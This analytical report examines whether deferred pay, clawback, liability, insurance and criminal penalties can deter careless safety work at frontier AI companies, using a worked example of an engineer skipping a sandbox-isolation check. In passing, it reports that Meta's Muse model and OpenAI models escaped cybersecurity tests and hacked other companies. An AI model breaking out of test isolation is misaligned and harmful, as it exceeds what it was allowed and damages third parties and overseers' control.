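# The limits of deferred pay and clawback against catastrophic and long-delayed AI harms

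## What are deferred pay and clawback, and when do they deter?

Deferred pay and clawback both keep part of an employee's earnings at risk after she has done the work. With deferred pay, the employer awards the money now but hands it over only after a set number of years. With clawback, the employer recovers money it has already paid. Both became common in banking after the 2007–08 financial crisis, on the reasoning that a trader who might lose last year's bonus will take more care over positions that could lose money next year.

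The idea is appealing for companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), because their staff earn very large sums, mostly in shares, and make decisions whose bad consequences may take a while to appear. But it may not carry over well, because the worst harms people fear from AI are far larger than any employee's wealth. These harms might also come to light only after the company has released the pay, and they could destroy the company that would have to reclaim it. How much each problem matters depends on how the schemes work, which is easiest to see with a single award.

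### One award, from grant to release

Suppose that in January 2027 a company awards an employee shares worth $1 million that vest, or become hers, in January 2030. Until then, the company can reduce or cancel the award if an event named in the contract happens, which is called malus. After that, the company has to ask for the money back or sue for it, which is called clawback. If the contract allows clawback for four years after vesting, the company can cancel or recover the pay until January 2034. Those seven years are the holding period, and the amount she could lose at any moment during it is her pay at risk.

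A trigger is the event that lets the company withhold or reclaim pay. A harm trigger requires damage, such as a customer losing money or a model breaking into somebody's network. A conduct trigger requires only a breach of duty, such as an employee signing off a test she never ran, whether or not it causes harm. Most careless acts do no harm, so a harm trigger would miss them.

Malus is easier to use than clawback because the company still has the shares and can cancel them with little more than a change to its own records. Clawback means recovering money from someone who may have spent it, paid tax on it, moved abroad or joined a competitor.

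Ordinary vesting is different from this kind of deferral. Technology companies commonly grant shares that vest in instalments, so an employee with a four-year grant still has three quarters of it to come after one year and half after two. To receive the rest, she usually only has to keep working there. Without a malus clause, the company can generally withhold those remaining shares only by dismissing her, and without a clawback clause it has no claim on the shares that have vested. A lock-up doesn't give the company a right to take shares back either. It is an agreement not to sell shares for some time after a company lists on a stock exchange, and the employee still owns them during that time.

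### Why bank regulators wanted them

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a banker could collect a bonus on one year's profits and keep it when the positions behind those profits later failed. Regulators came to see short-term bonuses as a key cause of excessive risk-taking. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published principles meant to curb them. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, describes the rules that followed in Britain, which made deferral and clawback over several years compulsory for top executives and a much wider set of "material risk-takers", who numbered 1,746 at Barclays alone. The three economists doubt that bonuses were the root cause of the risk-taking. In their model, bankers do what shareholders want. Shareholders expect the state to bail the bank out, and because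 this expectation lets them borrow cheaply for risky projects, they write contracts that reward the risks.

### How frontier AI companies pay

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures reported by Fortune (2026). That is more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, the year before it went public, and around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies at the same stage, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, which draws on the same reporting. OpenAI has also moved towards paying sooner. It told staff that it would end the six-month wait before their equity began to vest. In August 2025, after Meta had recruited more than 20 of its staff, OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses, a few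 of them worth millions. In rare cases, Meta offered senior staff at rival labs as much as $1 billion.

More detail is public about Anthropic, which filed a prospectus in October 2026 and, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, went public on 19 November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts the company's stock-based pay at $1.2 billion for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026. Even the 2026 figure leaves out restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of future shares, because Anthropic could not book their cost until the listing was probable. Most of these RSUs vest over four years of service, and only if the company lists. If Anthropic had listed at the end of June, it would have booked $2.9 billion for them immediately and another $23.7 billion over the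 following years.

Staff also hold options. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites the prospectus as showing that all outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion at the end of June, of which $50.1 billion had already vested. If Anthropic had introduced malus that day, it could not have applied it to about half of this option wealth. Only clawback could have recovered that half, and presumably only with the holders' consent.

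Senior executives' pay follows much the same pattern. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 package came to nearly $18 million, including $9.3 million in RSUs and $4.0 million in options. The options vested monthly during the year. One twelfth of the RSUs was due to vest in February 2026 and the rest quarterly, again provided that the listing went ahead. Financial Express also reports that, under chief financial officer Krishna Rao's contract, some extra equity vests if the company dismisses him without cause. This implies that he would not receive that benefit if dismissed for cause, which is about as close as the reported terms come to a conduct trigger.

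Vesting by time served rewards people for staying. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns about AI safety, told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He gave up the award by quitting, while a colleague who stayed would have kept hers even if she had cut a corner that nobody noticed.

Employees have also been able to sell vested shares for cash before a listing. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the holdings of people with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The next year it arranged $5 billion to $6 billion from outside investors for a sale open to employees with at least twelve months' service, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share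 sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. A tender offer that closed in April 2026 came to about $4.66 billion. OpenAI's 2025 sale came to $6.6 billion.

Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company next publishes results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Roughly 1.6 billion insider shares could come onto the market within 76 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The seven founders each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering itself, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which is about $280 million each before fees at the final price of $83. The restrictions on sales guard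 against insider trading and a sudden glut of shares, but they don't let the company recover the proceeds from someone whose work later turns out to have been careless.

There is no public report of an AI company going further and adopting a clawback linked to safety. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus mention conditions of service and listing, but not forfeiture for a safety failure. This is fairly weak evidence of absence, since ordinary staff's award agreements rarely become public, and long-listed developers such as Google, Microsoft and Meta may have general misconduct clauses that would cover a safety failure. Still, companies that do link executive pay to AI seem to have other aims. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements (the documents that listed companies send to shareholders before a vote) from 2026 and found 58 companies that include AI in executive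 incentives. Pearl Meyer's *AI in Incentive Plans* lists their aims as adoption, efficiency and business results. One industrial company had replaced an environmental and social component of its bonus with a target for using more AI.

Anthropic has some of the governance structure that a safety clawback would need. Its board has a safety and risk committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell as its members. Narasimhan also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay.

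### The clawback rule for listed companies

A different kind of clawback already applies to Anthropic, and would apply to OpenAI if it listed in the United States. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main reform law after the financial crisis, Congress directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed companies recover pay that was based on incorrect accounts. The SEC did not adopt the final version, Rule 10D-1, until October 2022, by three votes to two (Forvis 2022). The matching New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq standards took effect on 2 October 2023 (Grant Thornton).

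Under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a listed company must have a policy for recovering incentive pay from current and former executive officers when it has to restate its accounts, meaning that it corrects accounts it has already published. If an executive received a $3 million bonus for hitting a profit target but would have earned $2 million on the corrected figures, she owes the company $1 million. Recovery is "no-fault", in the words of a legal summary on Mondaq, so she owes the money even if she had no part in the error. The policy covers pay received in the three fiscal years before the company concludes that it must restate. A company that fails to adopt and follow such a policy faces delisting.

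A trust elects the majority of Anthropic's board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of Nasdaq's governance requirements. Rule 10D-1 still applies to it, because the rule covers controlled companies too, according to another summary on Mondaq. OpenAI is not yet subject to the rule. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has put off the company's listing until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

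The rule does very little, however, to prevent AI accidents. It covers the president, the principal financial and accounting officers, vice presidents who run a principal business unit or function, and other officers who make policy, but not an engineer who skips a safety check. A disaster also doesn't by itself make last year's accounts wrong, so a safety lapse could lead to recovery only indirectly, for instance if executives had kept a known liability out of the books and the company later had to correct them.

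Even for executives, much of the pay seems to fall outside the rule. The wording Mondaq quotes covers incentive pay based on reported financial information, so it seems not to cover RSUs that vest with time served and a successful listing. Those RSUs made up about half of Amodei's package for 2025.

Outsiders may also soon learn less about how companies apply the rule. On 13 November 2026, six days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the SEC proposed removing the clawback check boxes from the front of annual reports, along with some related disclosures. The duty to recover pay would not change, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026).

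### The deterrence condition

A clawback deters careless work only if the expected loss it adds exceeds what the employee gains by being careless. This is true whether the clawback comes from a regulator or a contract.

Suppose that the trigger occurs with probability p if she does her job properly and p + Δp if she doesn't. A trigger costs her something only if it comes within the holding period, which has probability h, and only if somebody then collects, which has probability c. The loss lies in the future, so she marks it down by a discount factor d. With pay at risk of W, her expected loss is p × h × c × d × W if she takes care and (p + Δp) × h × c × d × W if she doesn't. Subtract the first from the second and call her gain from the lapse G. The threat deters her if

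G < Δp × h × c × d × W

Her incentive to be careful depends on Δp, the amount that carelessness would add to the chance of a trigger, rather than the total chance. If her colleagues are reckless, she may well lose her pay through no fault of her own, but that risk gives her no reason to be careful because she faces it either way. Δp is the extra chance of damage under a harm trigger and the extra chance that somebody finds a breach under a conduct trigger, which may be far higher for the same act.

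The probability h is low for latent harm, where the cause is in place long before anyone notices the damage. The probability c depends on whether the company still exists, whether it is willing to pursue her and whether she still has the money. The discount factor depends on her personal discount rate, which is how much less she values money for each year it is delayed. At 10% a year, losing a dollar in four years matters to her about as much as losing 68 cents today.

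Since h, c and d are each at most one, the right-hand side cannot exceed Δp × W. Because the terms multiply, even middling values greatly weaken the threat. If all three are one half, it falls to an eighth of Δp × W.

The condition assumes that she is risk-neutral, so that a 1% chance of losing $1 million deters her as much as a certain loss of $10,000. Many people would dread the 1% chance more, and for them the formula understates the deterrent. It also leaves out conscience, reputation, dismissal and prosecution, which might restrain her when the threat to her pay doesn't. But the deterrent effect of that threat depends on her own estimate of Δp. An engineer who is sure that her system is safe will put Δp at zero, and no amount of pay at risk will change her mind.

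The employer also partly controls G. Hoffmann and colleagues note that when a regulator imposes deferral or clawback on bonuses, shareholders can still change salaries or the size of the bonus, and they cite evidence that banks have done so. An AI company that badly wanted to release a model on schedule could likewise respond to a clawback rule by offering a bigger launch bonus. They compare such rules to a tax on incentive pay, which reduces risk-taking only if it makes risky conduct more expensive for shareholders to encourage relative to prudent conduct. In their model, this depends on the length of the deferral, what employees could earn elsewhere and how risk-taking affects failures over time. The condition above is therefore best read as describing one employee under a fixed contract.

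### An engineer and a safety check

This report measures each limit of these schemes using the same example, with the same invented numbers. In the example, an engineer at a frontier AI company must confirm that a test environment has no internet connection before a model's hacking skills are tested there. Failures to isolate a test do happen. In August 2026, Meta said that a misconfiguration during a cybersecurity test had given its Muse model internet access, and the model hacked another company. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared pressure to race would lead people to "skip steps in the oversight process".

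The engineer has $4 million at risk for four years, under a harm trigger. Skipping the check is worth $20,000 to her, in time saved and a better chance of a bonus for finishing on schedule. It also doubles the chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

The $4 million is a realistic amount. Anthropic's $23.7 billion in unrecognized RSU cost, divided among the 5,300 people who worked there in September 2026, comes to about $4.5 million each. The real distribution is surely very uneven, and none of this stock is known to be subject to malus for safety failures. No comparable figure supports the probabilities or the $1 trillion.

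The scheme deters most strongly if any catastrophe comes within the four years, somebody is certain to collect, and she doesn't discount the future at all, so that h, c and d all equal one. Even then, the added chance of a trigger is only 1 in 10,000, which makes her expected loss on the $4 million $400. Her $20,000 gain is fifty times that, so she skips the check if money is all she weighs.

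## What happens when the harm exceeds everything the employee owns?

The company could take $4 million from the engineer, and perhaps her savings too if it sued, but nobody could make her pay for $1 trillion of harm. A person who cannot pay in full for the harm she has caused is called judgment-proof. Her victims go uncompensated, and she has less reason to take care beforehand because she could only ever pay for a small part of the harm.

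### Shavell's model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how liability affects such a person. In his model, her care costs her x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as she takes more care, though by less each time. An accident does harm of l. She owns assets of y, which are worth less than l. The total cost to society is the cost of her care plus the expected harm:

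x + p(x) × l

The efficient level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, a person must pay for any harm she causes, however careful she was. But she can't hand over more than she owns, so if she is risk-neutral she minimises

x + p(x) × y

When the harm exceeds everything the employee owns, a court can raise its award without changing how much care she takes, because she can't lose more than she has. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a potential liability of $100,000 exactly as she would treat one of $30,000. The employee therefore takes less care than is socially optimal, and if she owns little enough, she takes none.

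Under a negligence rule, she pays only if her care fell short of the legal standard, which the model sets at x*. She has more to gain from being careful than under strict liability, because meeting the standard frees her from liability instead of only making an accident less likely. Shavell proves that under a negligence rule people begin to take efficient care at some level of wealth below l, where strict liability would still leave them too careless. People with very little wealth ignore the standard and behave as they would under strict liability.

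How much wealth an employee needs before liability makes her take proper care depends on how much care reduces the chance of an accident. Suppose that doubling the money spent on care, x, always halves that chance, so that p(x) = k/x for a constant k. If the harm is l and her wealth is y, the efficient spending on care is √(kl), but under strict liability she spends √(ky). With wealth equal to 1% of the harm, she spends 10% of the efficient amount. Under a negligence rule, she compares the √(kl) that proper care costs with her cheapest careless option, which costs 2√(ky) in care and expected payments. Proper care is cheaper once her wealth exceeds a quarter of the harm. That is much less than the full amount she would need under strict liability, but for a $1 trillion harm it is still $250 billion.

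Shavell also distinguishes how carefully people do something from whether they do it at all. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because it compares the plant's benefits with what it could lose rather than with what everyone could lose. A negligence rule doesn't solve this, since a careful operator pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. For an AI company, the equivalent decision is whether to build or release a dangerous model. An engineer who has to run a check has little say in that decision, so her deferred pay mainly affects how carefully she runs the check.

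### What the engineer's check is worth

Under a harm trigger, the engineer's check is worth only $400 to her but $100 million to society, because it removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm. To make the check worth doing for the money alone, the company would have to put $200 million of her pay at risk, so that a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it would offset the $20,000 she gains by skipping the check.

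The company could instead exempt staff who had done their jobs properly, as a negligence rule does. The employee would then have a 2 in 10,000 chance of losing her pay if she skipped the check, and no chance if she did it. The check would be worth $800 to her, twice as much as before, and the company would need to put $100 million of pay at risk instead of $200 million. Both amounts are far below $250 billion because the check is a single, very cheap precaution, but they are still 25 to 50 times what she has at risk.

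The halving depends on her paying whenever a catastrophe follows a skipped check, even though half of those catastrophes would have happened anyway. If the company had to prove that her lapse caused the harm, and could always tell whether it had, her chance of paying would fall back to 1 in 10,000 and the sum would return to $200 million.

Because her loss stops at $4 million, the incentive stays the same as the stakes rise:

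| Harm if the catastrophe happens | Value of the check to society | Value of the check to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $400 | $400 |
| $10 million | $1,000 | $400 |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $400 |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | $400 |

Society wouldn't want her to spend $20,000 on the check to guard against a $10 million accident, but it would want her to spend almost any amount to guard against a $10 trillion one. Her deferred pay gives her the same $400 incentive to do the check in both cases. If she had time to guard against only one of these accidents, the threat to her pay would give her no reason to choose the larger one.

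The scheme still fails if the employee is risk-averse. Suppose she owns $5 million, including the $4 million at risk, and her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, a common way to model risk aversion. She would pay about $800 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the $4 million. That is twice what a risk-neutral person would pay, but only a twenty-fifth of what she gains by skipping the check.

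A few people at AI companies, such as Anthropic's founders, do have $200 million to lose. But the people with the most shares also gain the most from haste. If someone holds shares worth W, all of them at risk, and a lapse raises their value by a fraction g, perhaps because the model comes out sooner, she gains g × W and adds roughly Δp × W to her expected loss. Both amounts are proportional to W, so the size of her holding doesn't affect which is larger. With the engineer's probabilities, the threat deters her only if the lapse adds less than 0.01% to the share price, whether she holds $4 million or $4 billion. Paying people more in shares and making all of it forfeitable would therefore do nothing about this kind of gain.

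### The judgment against TEPCO's executives

A Japanese court once tried to make individuals pay for harm on something like this scale. In 2012, 48 shareholders of Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) sued five of its former executives on the company's behalf over the meltdowns at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which a tsunami had flooded the year before. Any money would go to TEPCO, much as it would under a clawback. The shareholders asked for ¥22 trillion (about $158 billion), which Fortune (2022) breaks down into ¥8 trillion to decommission the plant, ¥6 trillion to decontaminate the site and store the waste, and ¥8 trillion to compensate victims.

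In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five to pay ¥13.321 trillion, or $97 billion, the amount it said the disaster had cost the company so far. The D&O Diary's *Massive $97 Billion Verdict Awarded Against Fukushima Utility Executives* (2022) notes that the award far exceeded anything they could ever pay, and that any insurance TEPCO had bought for its directors would have covered only a small fraction of it. Fortune, citing the news agency Kyodo, reported that the four would have to pay as much as their assets allowed. An executive with $10 million would have lost all of it even if the court had awarded a thousandth as much and split the bill equally among the four.

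One of the shareholders' lawyers accepted that the four could not pay in full, but said that the ruling would send a message of deterrence. He had a point, although the amount beyond what they could pay added no deterrence. The D&O Diary notes that holding individuals responsible in this way was still new in Japan. If executives had previously thought that they would never have to pay anything, the ruling gave them reason to think it more likely, which matters even when their wealth limits the sum. The D&O Diary also questions whether people would still want to run a nuclear utility or an airport after such a judgment, and some able and careful people might well refuse.

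On 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, which AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) describes as probably the largest in a civil case in Japan's history. The court held that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

The two courts disagreed about a 2002 government assessment, which warned that a powerful earthquake could send a massive tsunami into the plant. According to law professor Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the District Court found the warning credible and blamed the executives for asking for more studies and delaying action for at least two years. The High Court thought the science was too uncertain and noted that other government bodies had left the assessment out of their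 own disaster plans. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court. Hamabe prefers the District Court's ruling and fears that the reversal will lead directors to believe nobody will ever hold them accountable for neglecting precautions.

This is a serious difficulty for the negligence rule, because Shavell's result assumes that people know what proper care is and that courts can recognise it afterwards. If the engineer thought that a court or company panel had an even chance of excusing her for skipping the check, the pay she would need to have at risk would double from $100 million to $200 million, and the advantage of exempting careful staff would disappear. The amount would have to be higher still if she feared that the court or panel might also wrongly blame her for a catastrophe after she had done the check properly.

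A skipped check is easier to judge than a decision to wait for better evidence about tsunamis. Many decisions about AI safety are probably more like the tsunami decision, because researchers disagree about which warning signs to take seriously.

### Making the company pay

Companies own much more than their employees do, so an obvious fix is to make the employer liable for the harm. Shavell says this reduces risk to the extent that the employer has its own assets at stake and can control the people who might cause the harm.

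Suppose the engineer's employer is worth $500 billion and would lose all of it in the catastrophe. Under strict liability, her check is then worth $50 million to the company. The company would pay for a second engineer to confirm the result, for software that blocks the test until somebody has run the check, or for a manager to look at the logs. It cannot give her the same $50 million incentive, since she still has only $4 million to lose, but it can make the check much harder to skip.

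Company liability therefore works well for cheap precautions but begins to fail when they become expensive. Suppose a safeguard costs $70 million and lowers the risk by as much as the check does. The company should adopt it, because it is worth $100 million to society. Under strict liability, however, it is worth only $50 million to the company, which would refuse. Under a negligence rule that required the safeguard, the company would adopt it, because omitting it would carry a 2 in 10,000 chance of losing $500 billion, an expected loss of $100 million.

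Companies run out of money too. TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without huge government support, according to Hamabe. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares possible AI catastrophes with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. A company worth $500 billion could in principle pay for Katrina four times over, but for only about 3% of the pandemic. Much of the company's value would probably vanish before any victim could claim it, because investors would sell their shares after the disaster.

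American law has not settled when an AI company would have to pay. The question became urgent after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that supporters of holding AI companies liable include Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, White House adviser David Sacks, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the breach, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing new models unless an outside group approves its safety measures.

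These cases will test laws that often depend on what a person knew or intended. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the newspaper that no "firm-busting case" had yet appeared, though he could imagine one. Under California's AB 316, a company sued over harm from its AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

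Some people want to go further and make AI companies strictly liable. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste, where a serious risk remains however careful people are. Judges and juries would not then have to decide from cutting-edge research whether a developer had been reasonably careful. He would let victims recover from both the company that hosts a model and whoever was using it. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* also supports the idea and notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on aviation in its early days, but it calls liability in general an "incomplete answer" to the problems of AI.

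Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that the rule might not work, could curtail open-source model development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that gives its model away can't control what people do with it and earns little from it directly, so it may decide that the risk isn't worth taking. If a developer must pay for its customers' mistakes, it may prefer to keep the model to itself and do the customers' work.

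Shavell's model gives a reason to take Kahn's first warning seriously. When a company cannot pay for the worst outcomes, strict liability gives it a weaker incentive to take care than a well-run negligence rule would. The case for strict liability is that courts may be unable to run a negligence rule well, and the TEPCO rulings support that concern. Strict liability also makes a company that is deciding whether to build a model count the harm it might do despite being careful, but neither rule makes it count harm beyond the value of its assets.

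### Requiring assets or insurance

Governments could require anyone doing something dangerous to have enough money to pay for the damage it might cause. This wouldn't work for individual staff, because a company that hired only engineers with $200 million to lose would have almost nobody to hire. It is possible for companies, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that a minimum keeps out companies that couldn't pay for an accident, including some that ought to operate because their benefits exceed the expected harm. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay the $100,000.

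For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm, so people whose assets fall between the two still couldn't pay for all of it. In his model, the requirement also doesn't make the people who meet it more careful. It could make companies more careful if it led owners to put in more capital, as other work he cites suggests, but owners can also shield assets from liability. A high minimum would probably leave frontier AI to the few richest developers, who aren't necessarily the safest.

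Compulsory insurance requires much less money up front. Shavell imagines a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, her expected liability is only $1,000. If the law makes her buy $500,000 of cover, she pays a premium of $5,000, so she has to take more of the harm into account when deciding whether to go ahead. She probably wouldn't buy this cover by choice, because much of the premium would go towards losses she would never have had to pay.

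The effect of insurance on the engineer's care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. Suppose her employer must insure against the whole $1 trillion, and a catastrophe from an unisolated test is the only risk on the policy. A fair premium is $100 million if she does the check and $200 million if she doesn't. If the insurer can tell the difference, the company saves $100 million by making sure she does the check, which is exactly what the check is worth to society. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way and the insurer would pay for the catastrophe, so the company has no financial reason to make sure she does it. The company would then be less careful than if it had no insurance and stood to lose $500 billion.

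Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks that insurance for such sums would be prohibitively expensive unless the law capped AI companies' liability, and that insurers would almost certainly have to pool their capacity to offer it at all. He uses $200 billion as an example of a level beyond which raising the cap would make companies cut back their activity rather than take more care. This figure is not an estimate of what insurers could pay, and it is only a fifth of the harm in the engineer's case.

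The cap hardly matters for her check. With $200 billion of cover, doing the check would save the company $20 million in premiums, a thousand times what it costs. With only $1 billion of cover, it would still save $100,000, provided that the insurer could see whether she had done it. The cap starts to matter for expensive precautions. A safeguard with the same effect on the risk would be worth adopting at any cost up to $100 million, but with $200 billion of cover the saving on the premium would pay for it only up to $20 million. So Trout's view that a much higher cap would lead to little extra care is right only if few useful precautions fall in that gap, and delaying a major release could easily be one that does.

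### The nuclear precedent

Trout models his proposal on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable for them. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the government would cover the risks that no insurer could take on. The cap need not favor the industry because, as Trout points out, bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If the law sets the cap well above that limit and requires insurance up to the cap, more money is at stake than before.

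He also expects the insurers to act as a kind of private regulator, as they do for nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers nuclear operators' liability to the public, regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect the plants. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer were fired as a result.

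That episode is encouraging because an outside body found carelessness and got senior people removed without waiting for an accident. But an AI company may be harder to inspect, because a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while a developer might run tests on a new model every day. To price the engineer's check properly, an insurer would need to know whether she had done it on a particular afternoon, so the company would have to keep logs that she couldn't alter. The insurer would also have to judge that skipping the check raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and no record of past accidents would be long enough to show this. Trout accepts that such data will be lacking and expects insurers to model the causes of accidents instead.

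Insurers have often failed to make their customers safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) acknowledges that some underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged superficial compliance. He concludes that insurance could reduce harm from frontier AI but is unlikely to do so without government intervention. His preferred law would require insurance only for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude. It would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers, and would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone controls. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

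The public still pays for harm above the cap. Government backing would compensate victims, but it gives a developer no reason to be careful unless the government charges for it and charges careless companies more. A developer that expects a free rescue has less to fear from a disaster, as banks did before 2008.

### Pooling liability across AI companies

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damage, every other frontier developer should have to contribute to the shortfall before anyone else pays. Riskier companies would owe more, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already do something similar with insurance companies, which help pay a competitor's claims when it fails.

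Making developers pay for their rivals' disasters is attractive mainly because it would give them a reason to stop each other from cutting corners. At present, a developer that spends more on safety may fall behind. Under this scheme, it might share safety tools with its rivals, agree on common standards and demand outside audits. Friedman would consider exempting such agreements from competition law.

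A company may take more risks if its rivals share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the company at fault pay until it has nothing left, and only then collect from the others. A company worth $500 billion would still lose all $500 billion before its rivals paid anything, so pooling would neither weaken nor strengthen its own incentive to be careful. Any extra care would have to come from pressure by its rivals, who would need to see inside its laboratories to spot unsafe practices. AI companies guard their research closely, and a competitor seems less likely than an insurer to learn that an engineer skipped a check.

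The pool could also fall short. Five companies worth $500 billion each could in theory cover $2.5 trillion, which is enough for the engineer's $1 trillion catastrophe but less than a sixth of the cost of the pandemic. A disaster at one AI company would probably also reduce investors' confidence in all of them. If their shares lost 70% of their value, the five would be worth $750 billion and could no longer cover the $1 trillion. Friedman also admits that his scheme needs effective liability law, because rivals have little to fear if courts rarely find AI companies liable.

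### Prison

A prison sentence doesn't depend on how much the offender owns, and Shavell suggests it for people who wouldn't be deterred by losing their assets. He adds that imprisonment is costly for society. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* argues that the risk of disaster would fall substantially if the people who run AI companies knew they might face criminal charges.

This might well be true of some executives, but a very small chance of prison deters people less than it might seem to. Suppose the engineer would go to prison if she skipped the check and a catastrophe followed. Her chance of that is 2 in 10,000, so prison would have to be as bad for her as losing $100 million to outweigh her $20,000 gain. That is $5 million for each year of a 20-year sentence. Many people would refuse to spend a year in prison for $5 million, and the threat might deter them. But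 people often accept small chances of terrible outcomes, for instance when they drive too fast.

Criminal law also usually requires more than a bad outcome. The main American law against hacking carries sentences of up to 20 years, but one of its central offences covers only people who break into a computer knowingly or intentionally. Common Dreams calls this a potential loophole, since a company whose model hacks someone can say it didn't know the model would do so. The engineer in the example didn't intend any harm either.

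Three of the TEPCO executives faced criminal charges as well as the shareholders' suit. Prosecutors sought five-year prison terms, but a court acquitted all three in 2019. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of two, according to *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power. The third, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024. The judges held that the 2002 assessment would not have led people to see a giant tsunami as a realistic possibility.

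Legislators could make it a crime to sign off on a safety check that nobody had run, whether or not harm followed. The engineer's chance of punishment would then depend on how likely someone was to discover the false sign-off. Her chance of losing her deferred pay under a conduct trigger would depend on the same thing.

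## What happens when the harm comes to light after the pay is released?

The calculations so far assume that any catastrophe caused by the engineer's skipped check would come within the four years that her pay is at risk. If it came in year five, she would already have the money and the company would have no right to take it back. Her expected loss must therefore be multiplied by h, the chance that the harm surfaces within the holding period.

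For an accident that happens the same afternoon, h is close to one, but it is much lower for latent harm. A skipped isolation check could cause latent harm if, for instance, the model used the open connection to leave malicious code on somebody's server and the code stayed inactive for six years.

### Which AI harms might surface late

One possible source of long-delayed harm is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had shared only with approved researchers, appeared on a public forum about a week after the release, and Meta had no way to recall the copies. But no thief is publicly known to have stored a frontier model for years and then done serious harm with it, so the long delay is conjecture.

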